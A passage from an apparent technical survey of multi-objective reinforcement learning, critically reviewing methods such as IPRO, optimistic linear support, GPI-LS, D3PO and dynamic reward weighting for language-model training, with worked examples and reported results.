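Their agent almost never learned this policy. When a ship arrives at B, its accumulated reward for success is zero whichever way it came, because the agent earns that reward only at the end. The direct flight home is faster than the indirect one and, considered alone, safe enough to meet the 88% target, so the agent chooses it. But the direct flight out loses 10% of the ships before they reach B, and flying directly both ways misses the target. After choosing the direct return, the agent can meet the target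 only by flying out indirectly, and that round trip takes longer than the best policy.

The agent found the best policy in one of 20 runs. Its estimates were noisy, so Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate that gradually fell to zero. With the noise removed, all 20 runs ended with the same slower policy instead of the best one.

They tried to fix this by giving a reward of −1 whenever a ship was lost. The expected reward at B then depended on how risky the outward flight had been, and all 20 runs found the best policy. But the new reward worked only because of the layout of the original task. When they added a stop on the direct route, so that losses happened one step after the choice, every run failed again.

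Another algorithm, MOSS, estimated how often the agent visited each state and what happened in episodes that missed it. MOSS also succeeded in all 20 runs of the original task. When Ding and colleagues swapped how long the two legs took, it failed in every run, partly because its statistics included episodes in which the agent was exploring at random.

The most reliable method was to choose a complete policy at the start of each episode and stick to it. This failed in only one run across all versions of the task, but it requires the agent to try every policy. With three actions, there are nine policies for two states and about 3.5 billion for 20. K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024, usually finds the best policy by taking the whole route so far into account, but the memory it needs also grows exponentially with the number of states.

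Noise is a separate problem that non-linear scores make worse. If a small error in a weighted sum makes the agent choose the wrong action, the loss is no larger than the error. With a threshold, the loss can be larger, because a slight overestimate can make a failing policy appear to pass. In one run, flying directly both ways succeeded several times in a row by luck, and the agent temporarily ranked it best. With the reward of −1 for lost ships, a constant learning rate reduced the number of successful runs from 20 to 10.

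### Averages that match no real outcome

In 2024, Vamplew and others identified a related problem, which they call value function interference. According to Ding and colleagues, it arises when one action can lead to several different reward vectors. The agent stores the average of these vectors, and a non-linear score of that average can be very different from the scores of the individual outcomes.

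When the clinic tosses a coin between treatments worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), an agent would learn the average, (5, 5), which has a min score of 5, although every patient's outcome scores 0. The agent would therefore reject the intermediate treatment, (4, 4), which scores only 4, even if each patient's outcome matters individually.

The agent's own behaviour can also cause interference, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent keeps switching between two later actions, one leading to (10, 0) and the other to (0, 10). The Q-values of earlier states drift towards a mixture of the two outcomes, even if the agent will eventually settle on one action. Noise makes the agent switch more often, so it can interfere with learning as well as with the final choice. Weighted sums avoid the problem because the score of an average outcome equals the average of the individual scores.

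### Searching the front region by region

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-linear score without choosing weights for each solution. Its method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), starts with a box that contains the whole front. It picks a point in the box and runs a learning algorithm to find a policy that beats the point on every objective. If the algorithm finds one, IPRO rules out everything this policy dominates and everything that would beat it on every objective. If the search fails, IPRO rules out everything that beats the point on every objective.

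In Deep Sea Treasure, IPRO would start with the nearest and farthest treasures and look for a trip that collects more than 1 unit in fewer than 19 steps. If it found the 50-unit treasure, which is 14 steps away, it would next look for more than 1 unit in fewer than 14 steps, or more than 50 units in fewer than 19. The search ends when every remaining gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

If the learning algorithm always gives the right answer, IPRO is guaranteed to find the front to within the tolerance. At each stage, it also gives a limit on how far away any missing solution can be, which methods that vary the weights usually can't do. The number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the tolerance divides each objective's range into ten parts, the worst case is 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four.

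In practice, the learning algorithm makes mistakes. Röpke and colleagues look for deterministic policies that can use memory, and finding one that beats a given point is NP-hard. They train neural networks on an augmented Chebyshev score, with accumulated reward as an extra input so that a policy can balance its objectives over time. For example, an agent that earns (3, 0) for collecting a parcel and (0, 3) for delivering one can alternate between them. At γ = 0.9, its discounted return is (15.8, 14.2), whereas a deterministic agent with no memory gets either (30, 0) or (0, 30).

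IPRO was tested with three learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. DQN learns Q-values and chooses actions one at a time. To optimise the average outcome, it would need the expected accumulated reward, but this is usually impractical to calculate, so it uses the reward from the current episode. Space Traders shows how choosing actions one at a time can go wrong even with the expected reward. PPO and A2C avoid this problem by adjusting the whole policy to improve the score of its average outcome.

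Röpke and colleagues measured the largest distance between any solution on the front and the nearest one that a method found. Lower numbers are better, and each is an average over five runs:

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
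| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, which use weighted sums, did worst on Deep Sea Treasure, as expected, and best on Minecart, a mining task designed to have a convex front. MO-Reacher, in which a robot arm tries to stay close to four balls at once, has a mostly convex front, but IPRO with A2C still came closest to covering it. DQN was the weakest of the three algorithms used inside IPRO on both larger tasks. This is consistent with the problem of choosing actions one at a time, but Minecart is the only random environment of the three, so other weaknesses of DQN probably contributed.

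These results are encouraging, but IPRO generally needed more training data than the methods it was compared with because it learns one solution at a time. Röpke and colleagues also had to estimate the true fronts by combining the solutions from all the methods, so the distances don't account for any solution that no method found.

### Adaptive smoothing and scores for single steps

Training a neural network with a non-linear score can fail even if past reward isn't the problem. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) try to make training more stable by changing the smoothness of the Chebyshev score. Their algorithm, PASTA, starts with a smooth score and gradually sharpens it. If more than 40% of the pairs of objectives conflict, meaning that an update that helps one would harm the other, PASTA makes the score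 smoother again. It also removes the conflicting part of each objective's update before adding the updates together, a step called gradient projection.

PASTA was tested on a wheeled robot that searches for objects while exploring an area and limiting its own exposure. Across eight weight vectors, PASTA achieved a hypervolume of 0.291, compared with 0.199 for the weighted sum and 0.122 for the ordinary Chebyshev score. Smooth Chebyshev scores with fixed smoothness achieved hypervolumes from 0.125 to 0.200, and the smoothest ones did best.

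The adaptive smoothing explains little of this improvement. Murillo-González and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 0.290 when they fixed PASTA's smoothness at 5, and 0.295 when they stopped the smoothness from responding to conflicts. Without gradient projection, the hypervolume fell to 0.187, below that of the plain weighted sum. The paper's equations also sum the projected updates without weights, so the Chebyshev score affects the policy only indirectly, by determining which objectives' value estimates get the most training. The experiment is good evidence for handling conflicts between updates, but not for using a non-linear score.

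*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tested a smooth Chebyshev score on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that must balance speed against energy use. Their algorithm, MORL-FB, learns a general model of the environment that it can adapt to different rewards. Replacing the weighted sum with the smooth Chebyshev score reduced the average utility from 7,690 to 6,330 and the hypervolume from 1.24 × 10⁸ to 1.00 × 10⁸.

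The utility comparison favours the weighted sum, because Chen and colleagues define utility as a weighted sum. Their formula for the Chebyshev score also seems to have the wrong sign, though this may only be a misprint. Maximising it as printed would favour the objective with the smallest weighted shortfall rather than the largest.

A more basic problem is that they score the reward from each step instead of the accumulated total. With the min score, an agent that earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1) would score 0 on both steps, although its total is (1, 1). An agent that earns (0.4, 0.4) twice would score 0.4 on each step, although its total is only (0.8, 0.8). Scoring each step separately therefore rewards balance at every step, even when alternating between objectives would earn more on both.

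## Choosing which weights to train on

Most methods for learning a set of policies use the weighted sum, which avoids the difficulties of non-linear scores. If the user's weights are unknown before training, the set has to include a good policy for any weights the user may later choose. There are infinitely many weight vectors and each training run takes a lot of computation, so a method has to select which ones to train on.

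### Grids and random draws

The simplest choice is an evenly spaced grid, in which every weight is a multiple of 1/H. Building a weight vector then means dividing H equal portions among m objectives, and there are C(H + m − 1, m − 1) ways to do this. (If H dots stand for the portions and m − 1 bars separate the objectives, C counts the ways to place the bars among the dots.) Steps of 0.1 correspond to H = 10:

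| Objectives | Vectors in the grid | Vectors with no zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 4 | 286 | 84 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 126 |

If each policy needed the 400,000 training steps that Shah and Jeewa used on Deep Sea Treasure, the grid for six objectives would take 1.2 billion steps. Only 4% of those runs would give any weight to all six objectives. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but if H is smaller than the number of objectives, every vector contains a zero. *The MOEADr Package* describes a method that combines several coarse grids, each scaled differently, so that some vectors give weight to every objective. For six objectives, grids with H = 3 and H = 2 have 77 vectors between them.

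Many algorithms also save time by reusing what they learn for one weight vector when training on neighbouring vectors. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) found that the average distance between grid vectors grows with the number of objectives, so neighbours are less alike and sharing between them is less useful.

The alternative to a grid is to draw weights at random, usually from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The distribution has one parameter per objective. If all the parameters are 1, every weight vector is equally likely. Equal parameters above 1 concentrate the draws around equal weights, and equal parameters below 1 favour vectors dominated by a single objective.

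Drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each objective and dividing each by their total produces too many balanced weight vectors. With two objectives, one of the weights exceeds 0.9 in only 11% of draws, compared with 20% under an even distribution. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, found similar clustering around 0.5 with Latin hypercube sampling, which draws numbers from equal intervals and then pairs and rescales them.

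Even a correct Dirichlet draw rarely produces a strong preference for one objective when there are many objectives. The chance that some weight exceeds 0.9 is 3% with three objectives and about 1 in 17,000 with six. An advantage of random draws is that the designer can stop after any number of them, but Williams and Cai point out that it is unclear when to stop.

### Many weights, few policies

Both approaches waste training runs because each supported policy is best for a range of weights. In Deep Sea Treasure without discounting, the best policy goes to the farthest treasure for about 87 out of 100 random weight vectors and to the nearest for the other 13. Felten's (2024) dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same waste on Pareto fronts with gaps, where training on weights aimed at a gap only finds the solutions at its edges again.

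Tao, Mosharev and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Optimization with Quantum-Annealing-Inspired Algorithms*, give an extreme example from outside reinforcement learning. Their task is to split a network into two groups to maximise the total value of the connections between them, under three different valuations. The Pareto front has 2,067 solutions. They solved the weighted problem exactly for finer and finer grids of weights, and the number of distinct solutions levelled off well below 100. Most of the front was therefore not optimal for any weights they tried.

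Williams and Cai suggest starting with a coarse grid and adding weights only between neighbours whose solutions are far apart. The search stops when it has found too few distinct solutions for the number of intervals it has searched. This saves some runs, but two distant solutions may have no other solution between them. In Deep Sea Treasure, the method would keep subdividing the interval around the switching weight of 0.128. A single run at exactly that weight would show that no other treasure does better.

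### Optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support, or OLS, looks for exactly these switching points, which it calls corner weights. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with neural networks. Suppose there are two objectives and w is the weight on the first. OLS could proceed as follows:

1. It trains one policy with weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). These return the value vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10), which score 10w and 10(1 − w).
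2. The two scores are equal at w = 0.5, so this is the corner weight. Both policies score 5 there.
3. OLS estimates how much a new policy could improve on this. The first two runs imply that no policy earns more than 10 on either objective. The most optimistic possibility is (10, 10), which would score 10, so the possible gain is 5.
4. It trains a policy at w = 0.5 and gets (7, 7). This scores 7, so OLS adds it to the set.
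5. The new policy ties with (10, 0) at w = 0.7 and with (0, 10) at w = 0.3. These are the new corners, and the old one is obsolete.
6. The run at 0.5 implies that no policy's two values add up to more than 14. At w = 0.7, the most optimistic vector is now (10, 4), which scores 8.2, so the possible gain is 1.2. The same is true at 0.3.
7. It trains at both corners. If neither run finds a score above 7, no corners remain and the search stops after five runs.

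If there had also been a policy worth (9, 4.5), the run at 0.7 would have found it or something better, because that policy scores 7.65 there. OLS would then have added the new vector and calculated new corners on either side of it.

Checking the corners is enough because the largest possible loss always occurs at one of them, for any number of objectives. Between two neighbouring corners, the best score in the current set follows a straight line. The best attainable score is the highest of many straight lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. If the two graphs meet at both corners, the best attainable score can't rise above that line between them.

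OLS can also find solutions that a grid misses. For example, if the treasure 14 steps away in Deep Sea Treasure were worth 100, a grid could miss it, but OLS would find it on the third run, at the corner weight 0.128, and finish after five runs.

One weakness is that the search starts by giving an objective zero weight, which can return dominated policies such as the 25-step route to the farthest treasure. The first corner would then be at 0.163, where the next run would replace the longer route with the direct 19-step one, so the search would need one extra run.

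These guarantees assume that every run finds the best policy for its weights. Mossalam and colleagues note that deep Q-learning doesn't ensure this, so they use the possible gain only as a guide for choosing which corner to try next, and skip corners where it is below a threshold. To save time, each run can start from the network trained on the nearest weights. Copying every layer except the last worked better than copying the whole network. Copying the whole network sometimes increased the error when the copied policy was already optimal for the new weights.

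They tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with altered values, so that the weighted sum could reach all ten treasures. Starting every network from scratch gave the largest errors. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the same approach to produce policies for reconfiguring a power grid.

### Gains that need no new training

OLS ranks corner weights by the most the agent could gain from training on them, which may be far more than training will achieve. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre et al., 2023) instead ranks them by a gain that the agent can already guarantee.

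Generalised policy improvement (GPI) combines old policies into a new one without further training. In each state, the agent looks up the Q-values of every action under every old policy, multiplies them by the new weights, and takes the action with the highest result. The combined policy is at least as good as every old one and can be better than all of them.

Suppose an agent passes two junctions. At the first it can earn (5, 0) or (0, 3), and at the second (3, 0) or (0, 5). A policy trained on the first objective earns (8, 0), and one trained on the second earns (0, 8). With equal weights, both score 4. At the first junction, the second policy's Q-values show that taking (5, 0) and then following that policy would earn (5, 5), which scores 5. No other combination of action and old policy scores more than 4, so the agent takes (5, 0). At the second junction it takes (0, 5), which scores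 2.5, over (3, 0), which scores 1.5. The agent's total score is 5, which is 1 more than either old policy's, and it needed no further training.

The algorithm, GPI-LS, trains next at the corner where this gain is largest. A better policy may still exist at a corner with no such gain, so GPI-LS eventually tries every corner. Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI-LS finds an optimal policy for every weight vector if each training run ends with an optimal policy. If each run ends within ε of the optimum, the final set of policies is also within ε of the optimum for every weight vector.

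GPI-LS was tested on Deep Sea Treasure with only 4,000 learning steps per round. The two measures were the largest loss at any weight vector and expected utility, which is the score of the set's best policy for each weight vector, averaged over many weight vectors. GPI-LS quickly brought the largest loss close to zero. A method based on OLS settled on a worse set because it accepted unfinished policies as optimal and then chose the wrong corner weights. GPI-LS can return to a weight vector until training there is complete. Envelope Q-learning, which trained on random weights, varied widely between runs and never caught up.

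### Predicting which weights will help

Prediction-guided search (PG-MORL), which Jie Xu and others introduced in 2020, chooses weights by predicting what each training run will achieve. According to *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024), PG-MORL keeps an archive of policies and fits a model of how training on different weights changes the results. It then trains on the weights that the model predicts will most improve the hypervolume and spacing of the front.

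A prediction based on little data may be wrong, so a method that always picks the weights with the best prediction can overlook good ones. In the published version of the same paper, Shi, Lynch and Agapitos (2025) address this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the prediction. The sum is called an upper confidence bound (UCB).

Their method divides the weight vectors into regions, 10 for two objectives and 36 for three, and trains one network per region. After each stage of training, it records how much each objective changed under the weights it used. It then fits simple linear models to random resamples of these records, averages their predictions, and uses their disagreement, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. For each candidate weight vector, the method adds βσ to the predicted values and calculates the hypervolume that would result. It trains on the best 10 candidates in each region,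 chosen from 100 for two objectives and 117 for three.

The bonus is the uncertainty multiplied by β = √(log(2t)/t), which falls from 0.83 at t = 1 to 0.23 at t = 100. Suppose one weight vector has a predicted gain of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted gain of 4 with an uncertainty of 3. The second scores higher when β is 0.83 (6.5 to 5.8), but the first scores higher when β is 0.23 (5.2 to 4.7). The search therefore tries uncertain weights early and relies more on its predictions later.

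Shi and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with three training runs per task. The table shows average hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row:

| Task | UCB | Prediction without bonus | Random weights | Fixed weights | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 5.60 | 4.72 | 4.56 | 4.45 | 4.75 (GPI-LS) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 2.20 (CAPQL) |
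| Walker2d | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.22 (GPI-LS) |
| Ant | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.81 (GPI-LS) |
| Hopper, two objectives | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 (GPI-LS) |
| Hopper, three objectives | 3.62 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.64 | 0.65 (GPI-LS) |

The UCB search has the highest hypervolume on five of the six tasks, but the highest expected utility on only three. On both versions of Hopper, one of the simpler variants matches or beats it on expected utility, and random weights are slightly better on the three-objective version. This is not very surprising, because the search chooses weights to raise hypervolume. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) warns that a varied set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume even if its average score across weights is low.

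The fairest test of the uncertainty bonus is the comparison with a version that is identical except that it lacks the bonus. The bonus raised hypervolume by 4% to 28%. The versions with random and fixed weights also used a coarser division of the weights, so their lower results don't come only from worse weight choices. Even the fixed-weight version beat PG-MORL on five tasks, which suggests that much of the full method's advantage over PG-MORL has little to do with the weight search.

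The method does save a lot of storage. On Hopper with three objectives, PG-MORL accumulated 4,023 policies, while the UCB method ended with 108.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

A network can also receive the weight vector as an input along with the state, so that one network represents a different policy for each set of weights. The user can then change the weights without retraining. Shi and colleagues do this within each region. When they tested their trained networks on up to 500 weight vectors instead of 10, hypervolume generally rose, so the networks had learned something about weights between those used in training.

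In 2019, Runzhe Yang and others developed an influential version called Envelope Q-learning. It reuses past steps under new weights, which is possible because a stored reward vector doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the submarine collected the treasure worth 16 while training on equal weights. The final step earned (16, −1), which was worth 7.5. The agent can later relabel this step with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which make it worth 0.7, and learn from it again, so one trip can improve the policy for many different users.

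Felten gives the update that the agent applies to each stored step:

q(s, a, w) ← q(s, a, w) + α[r + γq* − q(s, a, w)].

Here q is a vector of Q-values, α is the learning rate, and q* is the best vector available in the next state under the weights w. The agent searches for q* across all actions and across the values it has learned for other weights. If the agent found a route that also suits w while training on weights w′, the policy for w can adopt it immediately.

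Felten cautions that experience from one end of the front may be of little use at the other, because policies at the two ends visit very different states. Some algorithms therefore keep a varied stock of old experience instead of always discarding the oldest. Relabelling also requires an algorithm that can learn from old data, but PPO, which was used for many of the robot results, learns mainly from data its current policy has just collected.

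### When different weights produce the same behaviour

A network that receives the weights can still learn to ignore them and behave the same way for every user, usually following a safe compromise. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason CAPQL and some other methods found so few solutions on the Ant and Humanoid robots. The paper's method, D3PO, changes PPO in two ways to keep the network from ignoring the weights.

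PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but once an action's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, a positive advantage has no further effect. This limit keeps a single batch of data from changing the policy too much. Most multi-objective versions of PPO use the weights to combine the objectives' advantages, then apply the limit. D3PO estimates a separate advantage for each objective and applies the limit to each one before using the weights.

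For example, suppose an action has an advantage of 4 on speed and −2 on energy, so its combined advantage with equal weights is 1. Earlier updates have already made the action 30% more likely, which is past PPO's clipping limit. If PPO combines the objectives first, the positive total has no further effect. In D3PO, the speed advantage has no further effect either, but the negative energy advantage still lowers the action's probability. D3PO therefore does more to discourage actions that harm one of the objectives.

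The paper argues that combining advantages early destroys useful information, because opposing values cancel out 50% to 65% of their total size in its experiments. But a weighted sum should cancel some of these values, since an action that helps one objective as much as it harms another has no net value at equal weights. The paper also acknowledges that when the advantages are combined makes no difference until the limit takes effect, so its results are more convincing than this explanation of them.

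D3PO's other change is a penalty for responding too little to the weights. The algorithm slightly alters the weight vector w to get w′, and adds a multiple of

(KL(π(·|s, w) ‖ π(·|s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²

to the loss that it minimises. KL measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities, ‖w − w′‖₁ is the total change in the weights, and α now sets how strongly behaviour should respond to that change. If w is (0.5, 0.5), w′ is (0.55, 0.45) and α is 1, identical behaviour gives a penalty of 0.01, and a KL difference of 0.1 gives none.

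The penalty assumes that different weights require different behaviour, which isn't always true. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, the same trip is best for most weights, so the penalty would push the agent away from a policy that is already right. The penalty makes more sense for robots that can adjust their speed gradually.

The paper compares D3PO with five other methods, giving each 5 million steps of experience. The table shows its lead over the best of them on each measure:

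| Task | Objectives | Lead in hypervolume | Lead in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 13% | 6% |
| Hopper | 3 | 29% | 9% |
| Ant | 2 | 146% | 84% |
| Ant | 3 | 238% | 63% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 94% | 51% |
| Building control | 9 | 22% | 2% |

The improvements on Ant and Humanoid are large on both measures. The 22% lead in hypervolume on building control is much less impressive than it looks, because hypervolume multiplies the nine objectives together and doing 2.2% better on each is enough for that lead. Still, three of the five other methods failed to finish that task within five days, and GPI-LS could not finish any of the six tasks. The comparison doesn't include the UCB search of Shi and colleagues.

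Shorter experiments of 1.5 million steps tested the two changes separately. On Humanoid, the full method achieved a hypervolume of 3.76. This fell to 2.32 without the diversity penalty and to 1.50 with early weighting, and in both cases the policy collapsed to a single solution. Making the penalty 100 times stronger had almost no effect, but setting α to 0, which rewards identical behaviour, caused the policy to collapse again. The penalty mattered much less on the other robots. Removing it lowered hypervolume from 1.30 to 1.22 on Hopper and from 1.91 to 1.86 on Ant, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

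## Changing the weights during the training of language models

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often want responses that are correct, short, clear and harmless, and these aims can conflict. They usually give each aim a fixed weight, but several recent methods change the weights during training. Fixed weights sometimes give poor results. Papers often justify changing them by saying that fixed weights cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, but this explanation is doubtful for language models.

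### Where the weights enter

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but usually receives rewards only when the response is complete. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) therefore treats each prompt as a state and each whole response as a single action. In its maths experiments, a response earns 1 for accuracy if its final answer is right, 1 for clarity if it sets out its steps, and 1 for conciseness if it is shorter than the average response so far in training. In its safety experiments, a toxicity classifier scores harmlessness from 0 to 1.

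The simplest method trains on the weighted sum of the rewards. Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, had a length reward with an explicit weight, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Many developers then use the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

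Weights can also be applied after training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two methods that start from one specialist model per objective. Rewarded Soup takes a weighted average of the specialists' parameters, while MOD mixes their predictions for the next token. The paper's own method trains a single model that takes the weights as an input, like some of the robot policies in the previous section.

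### The best policy under a penalty

Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the original model. In the objective that *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) gives, the weights multiply the rewards but not the penalty. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the original probability of response y, r(y) its reward vector and β the strength of the penalty. With KL divergence as the penalty, the aim is to maximise

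E[w · r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(w · r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives w · r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lu and Jiang derive the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that DPO, a popular method that needs no separate reward model, also relies on this formula.

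Suppose the original model is equally likely to write three responses, whose rewards for correctness and brevity are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With β = 0.1, the optimum changes with the weights as follows:

| Weights | Probabilities of the three responses | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 42%, 42%, 16% | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 63%, 23%, 14% | (0.68, 0.29) |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 79%, 11%, 11% | (0.83, 0.15) |

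A smaller β makes these changes more abrupt. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that a weak penalty concentrates the model on the best responses for one set of weights, so it does worse under other weights.

The formula also implies that, if the weights add up to 1, π* is proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · …, where πᵢ is the best policy for objective i alone under the same penalty. In theory, a developer could train one specialist per objective and combine them to get the optimum for any such weights without further training. MOD does roughly this, combining the specialists' predictions one token at a time.

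### Is the front non-convex?

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* states that fixed weights provably miss non-convex regions and therefore give suboptimal results. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar claim, while *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) says only that weighted sums may miss them.

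But there are no such regions if the model can give any probability to any response, because randomising makes the attainable set convex. In the example above, (0.4, 0.4) lies below the line between the other two responses, but choosing between those two with equal probability gives (0.5, 0.5) on average.

The KL penalty doesn't change this conclusion. KL divergence is convex, so the penalty for a blend of two policies is never more than the average of their penalties. If we count closeness to the original model as another objective, the front therefore still doesn't curve inward. The penalty also prevents ties, much like the entropy bonus in CAPQL, so the optimum moves smoothly as the weights change.

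*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that sampling responses makes the relationship between a model's parameters and its objectives highly non-linear and non-convex. This is true, but it doesn't make the set of attainable average scores non-convex. Suppose correctness and brevity are each scored 0 or 1, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of a long, correct response to 1/(1 + e^−θ). The model otherwise writes a short, wrong one. The probability is a curved function of θ, but the attainable average scores lie on the straight line between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

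A real model can't set the probabilities for every prompt independently, so its front may be non-convex, as Hu and colleagues found for small linear networks. Lu and Jiang also object that the convexity results for reinforcement learning rest on strong assumptions. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that a real model's front is convex, but it isn't evidence that the front is non-convex or that non-convexity explains the poor results.

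Sampling and optimisation are simpler explanations. Suppose the original model writes a short, correct response 1% of the time, and the algorithm samples eight responses per prompt. About 92% of the groups then contain no such response, so most updates can't reinforce it directly, even though it would be much more likely under π*.

A user who reads only one response may still prefer (0.4, 0.4), but changing the weights during training doesn't provide the non-linear score needed to represent this preference.

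### Weights that respond to progress

A better argument for changing the weights is that objectives plateau at different times, as *SPARD* (2026) notes. Fixed weights can waste training on an objective that has stopped improving. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* tests two ways to adjust the weights in response to progress.

The first starts with weights from the user. After each training step, the program tests the model on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the amount of hypervolume that the new result adds to the best results so far. In the next step, it multiplies the total reward of every response by

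0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV).

The factor is 0.5 if there is no gain, about 0.65 for a gain of 0.1, and never more than 2. It is the same for every objective, so their relative weights don't change. Standard GRPO would cancel the factor, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is multiplied by the same factor.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the MATH-500 set of maths problems. They compared the method with fixed weights under three learning algorithms and three sets of weights. The method did better than fixed weights on accuracy, length and clarity together in four of the nine comparisons. In one of these, which used GRPO and gave accuracy half the weight, accuracy was 0.850, compared with 0.832 for fixed weights, and average length was 619 tokens, compared with 701. If GRPO cancelled the factor, this difference was due to chance.

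The second method needs no weights from the user. For each objective i, the program calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which changing the parameters raises that objective fastest. It then updates the weights in two steps:

1. Calculate the influence Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + …), which is high if objective i can still improve quickly or if improving it also helps the others.
2. Multiply wᵢ by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η and μ control the size of the change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

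For example, gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1) have influences of 4 and 1. If η/μ is 0.1, equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing. This may be an efficient way to learn, but the final weights don't represent anyone's preferences.

The gradient-based method did better than equal fixed weights in the same experiment, but the advantage mostly disappears in a comparison with fixed weights from the hypervolume experiment. Each cell below gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints. The last column used weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375:

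| Algorithm | Equal fixed weights | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, hypervolume experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.830, 861, 0.960 | 0.836, 650, 0.980 | 0.837, 650, 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.760, 1,336, 0.850 | 0.802, 1,202, 0.868 | 0.778, 676, 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.820, 847, 0.937 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 | 0.830, 565, 0.967 |

The gradient-based experiment used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively removed the limit on how far one update could change the policy. These settings seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice between fixed and changing weights. This again suggests that the results were due to optimisation rather than the shape of the Pareto front.

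The gradient-based method also reached its best results an average of about six steps sooner, out of roughly 70 steps. Both methods beat fixed weights on further maths and database problems. On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses consistently reduced accuracy and the methods helped little.

The comparison also included PAMA, from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025). PAMA is guaranteed to converge to a point where no small change improves every objective, but here its accuracy was only about 0.36, with responses of more than 1,900 tokens. This may be partly because the experimenters had to write their own implementation, as PAMA's code wasn't public.

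Other methods adjust the weights more directly. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from rewards that are already near their maximum. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses five rewards to train an assistant that suggests further edits to a picture. It adjusts only the weights on length and diversity, based on how the latest batch compares with set targets. The targets make this approach easier to interpret, because a developer can say how much diversity is enough.

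### Normalising each reward first

Even with fixed weights, the way an algorithm rescales rewards can change how much each objective counts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO can lose information when it rescales the total reward. Suppose GRPO samples two responses and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better response satisfies one objective in the first case and both in the second.

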